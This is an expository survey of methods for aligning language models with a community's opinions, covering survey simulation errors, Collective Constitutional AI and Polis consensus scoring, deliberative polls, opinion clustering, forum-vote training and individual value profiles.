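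Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction, seven appeared to have reversed, and four had hardly moved. The trends in the other 19 were too uncertain to classify, even with national samples and about two decades of data. Few online communities will have nearly this much information about their own past.

The researchers also asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for each country's answers in particular years. The models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions but tended to lag several years behind. They captured only part of the real change, added movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. *ChronoCulture* (2026) reports a similar fault in Llama-3.3-70B. When people's answers barely changed between surveys, the model's answers stayed the same only 64.5% of the time and changed by a large amount in 9.2% of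 cases.

These were prompted models, and training on fresh survey data might bring them up to date. It is less clear whether it would help them predict later opinions. The SubPOP experiments don't test this, because 12 of the 14 Pew surveys used for testing were older than any used for training. Suh and colleagues list changing opinions among the questions they leave open.

A change in one opinion rarely seems to spread to others, so a developer who finds that a group has changed its mind about gay marriage would have to survey the group again on taxes and policing.

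### Errors that disappear in the total

A model can match a group as a whole and be wrong about the people in it. If a group consists of separate subgroups $g$ with population shares $w_g$, its overall split is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Many different sets of subgroup figures give the same total. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the views of two subgroups, so its error is zero for the whole population and 60 points for each subgroup. An error about a small subgroup has little effect on the total even if no other error cancels it. A model that is 50 points out about a tenth of a community and right about everyone else is only five points out overall.

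Real tests show milder versions of this. In Huang and Lee's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on whether vaccines are safe was 0.60 points for Democrats and 1.62 for Republicans, on a five-point scale. Ziaei's fine-tuned Tulu model correctly predicted 60.9% of Nigerians' answers, above its average for all 12 countries, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the five Western countries. Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess for each person, because individuals are hard to predict. But Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses would keep about 31% of the spread on average, so the model lost differences it could have predicted from the descriptions.

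When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 people in the test. A developer might well want a chatbot to say that, but it poorly describes opinion in Kenya, where the average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10.

Loose constraint makes these errors harder to find. If opinions all followed party, checking the model's answers for each party would be enough. But a group may divide by age on one issue, by religion on another, and by no recorded trait on a third. A survey soon has too few people to check every combination of traits. Splitting a survey of 1,000 people by three parties, four age groups and three levels of education leaves about 28 people in each combination, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

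The SubPOP results show this problem even for groups defined by a single characteristic. After training, Llama-2-7B's average error was 0.159 for Muslims and 0.097 for white Americans. Much of the difference may come from how few Muslims were interviewed, rather than from bias. Muslims made up less than 1% of one typical Pew sample, and resampling the survey's own respondents produced an error of 0.089 for them, compared with 0.012 for white Americans. A better training method can't remove this uncertainty from the survey estimates the model is trained to match.

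## What else could a community-level target be built from?

Larger surveys would give better estimates for small subgroups, but they wouldn't make a group's members agree or make each member's opinions fit together. Developers have also built targets from principles that members vote for, clusters of people who answer alike, comments that a forum rewards, and descriptions of individuals. These targets still depend on some of the four claims about coherence: that each member's opinions fit together, that those opinions last, that members agree, and that the combined profile is consistent.

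### Principles that members vote for

People who disagree about immigration might still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

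Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants submitted 1,127. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

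$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They call this score group-aware consensus. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one support a statement. About 82% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.52. A statement that 80% of each group supports is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.64.

The researchers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution for its own models. The cut-off score was 0.723. They reworded the statements as instructions, such as one to choose the most respectful response, and used them to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against written principles. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's constitution.

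About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on them did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public constitution's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often. A target made only of what people agree on may lead a model to stay neutral where they disagree.

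This method requires members to agree on the principles and the principles to be compatible, but members' opinions on different issues don't have to fit together or differ from those of outsiders. The high cut-off helps a little, because every statement had the support of at least 72.3% of each group. If the people who voted on each statement were typical of their group, at least 17% of each group would agree with any three statements, but the cut-off doesn't guarantee that anyone would agree with the whole list.

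Principles can also conflict in practice without contradicting each other. Everyone might want a chatbot to be honest and kind, but that doesn't settle what it should tell someone who has written a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle.

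*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". Multiplying the shares partly answers this by giving each opinion group something close to a veto, but it protects only the groups that Polis detects. If the same 10% of people reject every principle and are spread evenly across the two groups, each principle could still have 90% support in both and score 0.81.

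CIP's *Community Models* lets any group use the voting process. The model compares each question with the group's constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it, all without being retrained. The groups that tried *Community Models* included Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences.

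The Second Life Project wanted a model that would always recommend talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer, because standard advice can put former prisoners at risk. Outsiders would probably have missed this, but the preference seems to come more from what members know about their situation than from values that set them apart.

All three groups completed a constitution, but members then made little use of the models. CIP found that people could get what they needed by prompting an ordinary chatbot, and that they tended to propose abstract values before concrete needs. People can easily agree that an AI should "be fair", so strong support for such a principle may hide disagreement about what it requires. CIP now thinks the method would better suit institutions such as hospitals or school districts, where no individual can change how the system behaves.

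### Does deliberation find agreement or create it?

Polis participants don't talk to each other, although CIP describes these polls as deliberative. The votes mostly record people's reactions to short statements, so the amount of agreement depends partly on who writes the statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that 29% of votes on the organisers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17% on participants' own statements.

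When Polis chooses which statement to show next, it normally also favours those that earlier voters agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported would have 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposed, if they were otherwise equal. This doesn't directly change the share of voters who agree with either statement, but it means people see a selection skewed towards popular statements. A software error turned this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using that period to measure its effect.

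In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them information, have them discuss the issues in small groups, and survey them again. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* reports on the first one, in which 301 British people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime.

If discussion created agreement through social pressure, members of the same small group should end up with more similar opinions. *Deliberative Distortions?* tested this on 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. Groups showed only a slight tendency to converge, and no regular tendency to become more extreme or to adopt the views of socially advantaged members.

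People do change their minds, though. Participants in EuroPolis, a three-day event before the 2009 European elections, became more liberal on immigration and more pro-European than a control group. Smets and Isernia found that participants' predispositions affected these changes more than a purely deliberative account would predict.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, ran an experiment within a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns before they discussed expanding the airport, and the other half discussed the airport first. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could separate the effect of discussing an issue from the effect of attending the event. Discussion had only a slight effect on views about the airport, which was already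 a prominent local issue, and a much larger effect on views about revenue-sharing, which few people had thought about.

One would expect this if many people had no settled opinion on revenue-sharing and formed one during the event. Deliberation can therefore lead people to form opinions without producing much agreement.

Deliberation might also make a group's opinions more consistent. Farrar and colleagues measured how close participants' rankings came to being single-peaked, meaning that the options can be lined up so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. People who share such an order can still disagree about which option is best, but majority votes between pairs of options can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There is less evidence on whether deliberation makes each person's opinions on different issues more connected.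 *A different take on the deliberative poll* criticises earlier research for looking almost entirely at changes in aggregate opinion.

A developer who uses the results of deliberation aligns the model with what a community might think after discussing the issues. Supporters would say this is better than recording guesses. But most members didn't take part in the discussion, and they may not recognise the resulting views as their own.

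### Groups that come from the answers

A developer can group people by how they answer instead of by a label such as "Catholic" or "Brazilian". Polis places voters on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote similarly close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters. Because the minimum is two, even a community whose members all agree will usually seem to contain at least two camps.

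The number of clusters can determine which principles a community adopts. Suppose 20 of 100 people reject a principle. If Polis finds two equal groups with ten of these people in each, the principle scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If Polis puts all 20 in their own group, the principle scores zero.

Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes in 112 conversations. The number of clusters matched what Polis had reported in only 70 of them, and was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final clusters can depend on the earlier ones. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better.

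Other clusters have been much more stable. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) divided people's proposals for the city budget of Austin, Texas, into three clusters. After resampling and reclustering, 98.6% of the 2020 proposals and 96.7% of the 2021 proposals kept the same cluster label.

However, stable clusters aren't necessarily real groups. Suppose the opinions of 1,000 people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100. An algorithm told to find two clusters will cut the line near 50. In a new sample, the cut will typically move by about one point, so about 99% of people will keep their label even though there is no gap between the two "groups".

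Latent class models handle uncertainty about the groups more openly. They assume that each person belongs to a hidden class and that, within a class, answers to different questions are unrelated. If a share $\pi_k$ of people belong to class $k$, the probability of a whole set of answers is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j P(y_j \mid k)$$

Dividing a community into classes can preserve combinations of answers that a single profile loses. In Town A, 40 people in 100 wanted more housing and more parking, 40 wanted neither, ten wanted only housing and ten wanted only parking. Two classes of 50 reproduce these figures if 89% of one class and 11% of the other say yes to each question. A developer could then train on two profiles instead of one that is evenly split on both questions. But a model that places residents along a single left-right line would fit Town A equally well, so a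 good fit doesn't show that the town has two kinds of people.

*Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) applied a method of this type to 1,566 Americans in a 2011 opinion poll and found eight classes, one of which had five members. The method also records how often each pair of people falls into the same class across many possible solutions, which shows whose class membership is uncertain.

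Clusters can work even if the whole community doesn't agree, as long as people's answers are related to each other. If most opinions are stable but idiosyncratic, as Lauderdale and colleagues found, a few clusters can't capture much of them. People also have to stay in the same cluster over time, which a single survey can't show.

### What members reward or write

Votes in online forums are attractive as training data because people choose which forums to join, and their votes are real actions rather than survey answers. Kumar and colleagues trained their model, ComPO, on Reddit votes. Comments posted early get more votes because more people see them, so the team counted a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the one it was compared with and still got at least twice as many votes.

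Adding the forum's name made little difference on most topics when the model learned only to imitate the winning comments. The name helped only when the model also learned from pairs of winning and losing comments. The advantage was largest in the political forum r/Conservative, where raters favoured ComPO's answers by 51% to 28%. That comparison used only 29 questions, so the margin of error on the gap is at least 18 points. Across all the forums, 42% of the raters were new to the forum they were judging.

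Training on votes requires members to agree about what deserves a vote and to keep rewarding the same things, but it doesn't require their opinions on different issues to fit together. The main objection is that people vote for many reasons besides values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined feedback from people who had chosen between chatbot responses in conversations about values or controversial subjects. People gave agreement with the response's values as a reason in only 11% of the feedback, and mentioned helpfulness in 56%. Votes may still be a good guide for a model that writes comments in the same forum, because it should also match members' taste in humour or detail.

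*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses what communities write instead of how they vote. Its six small models were trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, with separate models for news and Reddit. When a user asks a question, each small model writes a comment. A larger model can then summarise the comments, choose the one that best reflects a requested perspective, or produce answer probabilities from each comment and average them, weighted by each community's share of the population.

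On average, the summaries covered 68.5% more of the values relevant to a situation than the alternatives. When ChatGPT was asked to answer survey questions as a particular American group would, the method raised its accuracy in predicting the group's most common answer from 53.1% to 56.4%. The method also brought answers closer to national survey results, though much more for the United States than for Nigeria. Adding a model trained on text about African cultures reduced the remaining error for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%.

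Being able to add a community without retraining the large model is an advantage, and the communities don't have to agree with each other. But the method depends on each small model's text representing a community, and "right-wing news" is a type of publication, not a group that people join. The large model may also not use the small models' comments. Only about half of them were reflected in its final answers, and a third of the sentences in those answers contained material that none of the small models had supplied. This may help explain why Suh and colleagues found the method so poor at reproducing how real groups divide.

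### A written profile of each person

A developer can also describe individuals instead of using group averages. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. For someone judging whether comments are toxic, the description might mention a high tolerance for offensive language. The researchers trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description.

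They measured how useful a description was by how much it reduced the second model's error on people it had not seen before:

$$I = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item, description})$$

Here $H$ is the average prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual rating. The researchers also tried demographic facts and the past ratings themselves in place of the description.

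Past ratings predicted best, and the written profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings on the four largest datasets. Demographics usually added little, except in an American opinion survey, where they predicted better than the profiles because the demographic data included political affiliation.

Sorensen and colleagues then grouped people by profile. Two clusters predicted toxicity ratings better than raters' countries did, and four predicted survey answers better than respondents' political ideology did. In the survey, the clusters largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives, but in the toxicity data they cut across every demographic group. The comparison favours the clusters, however, because the researchers assigned each new person to a cluster using that person's own past ratings, which a developer who knows only that someone is Brazilian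 doesn't have.

Individual profiles require each person's judgments to stay stable over time and fit together well enough that some predict others, but they don't require members of a group to agree. The tests mostly stayed within one kind of task, such as judging toxicity, so they don't show that a profile based on toxicity ratings would predict someone's views on pensions.

A more basic objection is that different values can lead to the same ratings, so the model may describe values the person doesn't hold. People also may not want a company to infer their values at all. Sorensen and colleagues reply that people can read and correct a written profile, unlike most of the data companies use to model people's behaviour. They have not yet tested whether people feel the profiles represent them.

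### The group as a starting guess

Most people won't have rated anything before their first conversation with a chatbot, so a model may have to start from information about their group. Yao and colleagues suggest treating that information as an "informative, revisable prior", meaning a starting guess that the model updates with information about the person. The guess shouldn't override what the person says.

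Their dataset, Re³Culture, shows why the guess should be cautious. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires about their values, then ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. Using someone's questionnaire to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a situation worked about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers used a language model to match values in the situations to those in the questionnaire, and its mistakes may have lowered the figure. But priorities also changed with the subject. On average, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, and well below it in questions about personal life choices.

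Yao and colleagues don't say how quickly a model should revise its guess, but standard statistics gives one answer. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of a single remark among the group's members. After $n$ remarks on a subject, the best estimate of a person's opinion puts this weight on the group's average, and the rest on the average of the person's own remarks:

$$w = \frac{1 - \rho}{1 - \rho + n\rho}$$

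Suppose a group's average support for a policy is 7 out of 10, while one member's remarks suggest support of 3. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the estimate changes as follows.

| Remarks about the policy | Weight on the group | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 17% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.4 |

This calculation applies to indirect hints. If the person says plainly that they oppose the policy, the model should accept that at once, even if a statistician would expect their next survey answer to be a little closer to the group's average.

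Remarks on other subjects should reduce the group's weight much less. Suppose the group also averages 7 on a second policy, and members' real opinions on the two policies correlate at 0.3. If one remark suggests that a member's support for the second policy is 3, the estimate of their support for the first should fall only from 7 to 6.4. Even unlimited evidence that their support for the second is 3 would lower the estimate only to 5.8. Someone who differs from their group on taxes may still be typical of it on policing, so a model needs a separate weight for each subject.

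The starting guess is more useful when members agree, but it doesn't require them to. If differences between groups account for 5% of the variation in opinions, starting from the group's average instead of the overall average reduces the expected squared error by 5%. After one remark, the advantage falls to about 3%.

Some systems can't adapt to each person in this way. A hospital needs one set of triage rules for all its patients, however much their values differ. Patients can help choose the rules, but those who disagree with them can't override them by telling a chatbot what they think.
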